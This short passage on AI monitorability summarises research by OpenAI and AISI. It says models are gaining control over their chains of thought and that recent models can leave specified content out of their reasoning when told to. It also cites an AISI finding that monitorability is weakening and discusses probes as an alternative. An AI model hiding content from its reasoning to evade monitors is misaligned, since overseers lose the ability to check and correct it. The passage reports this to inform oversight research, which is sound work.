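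Models may also gain more control over what they do write. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control over their chains of thought, and less when they reasoned for longer. In November, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning (training with rewards) and training on model-generated text can increase this control. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

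Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Probes don't depend on the reasoning text in the same way, so they become more attractive as that text becomes less informative. But reading an agent's own hidden states requires the developer's cooperation, and the detectors in *HACKTRACE* have so far been tried only on open models with up to 14 billion parameters.
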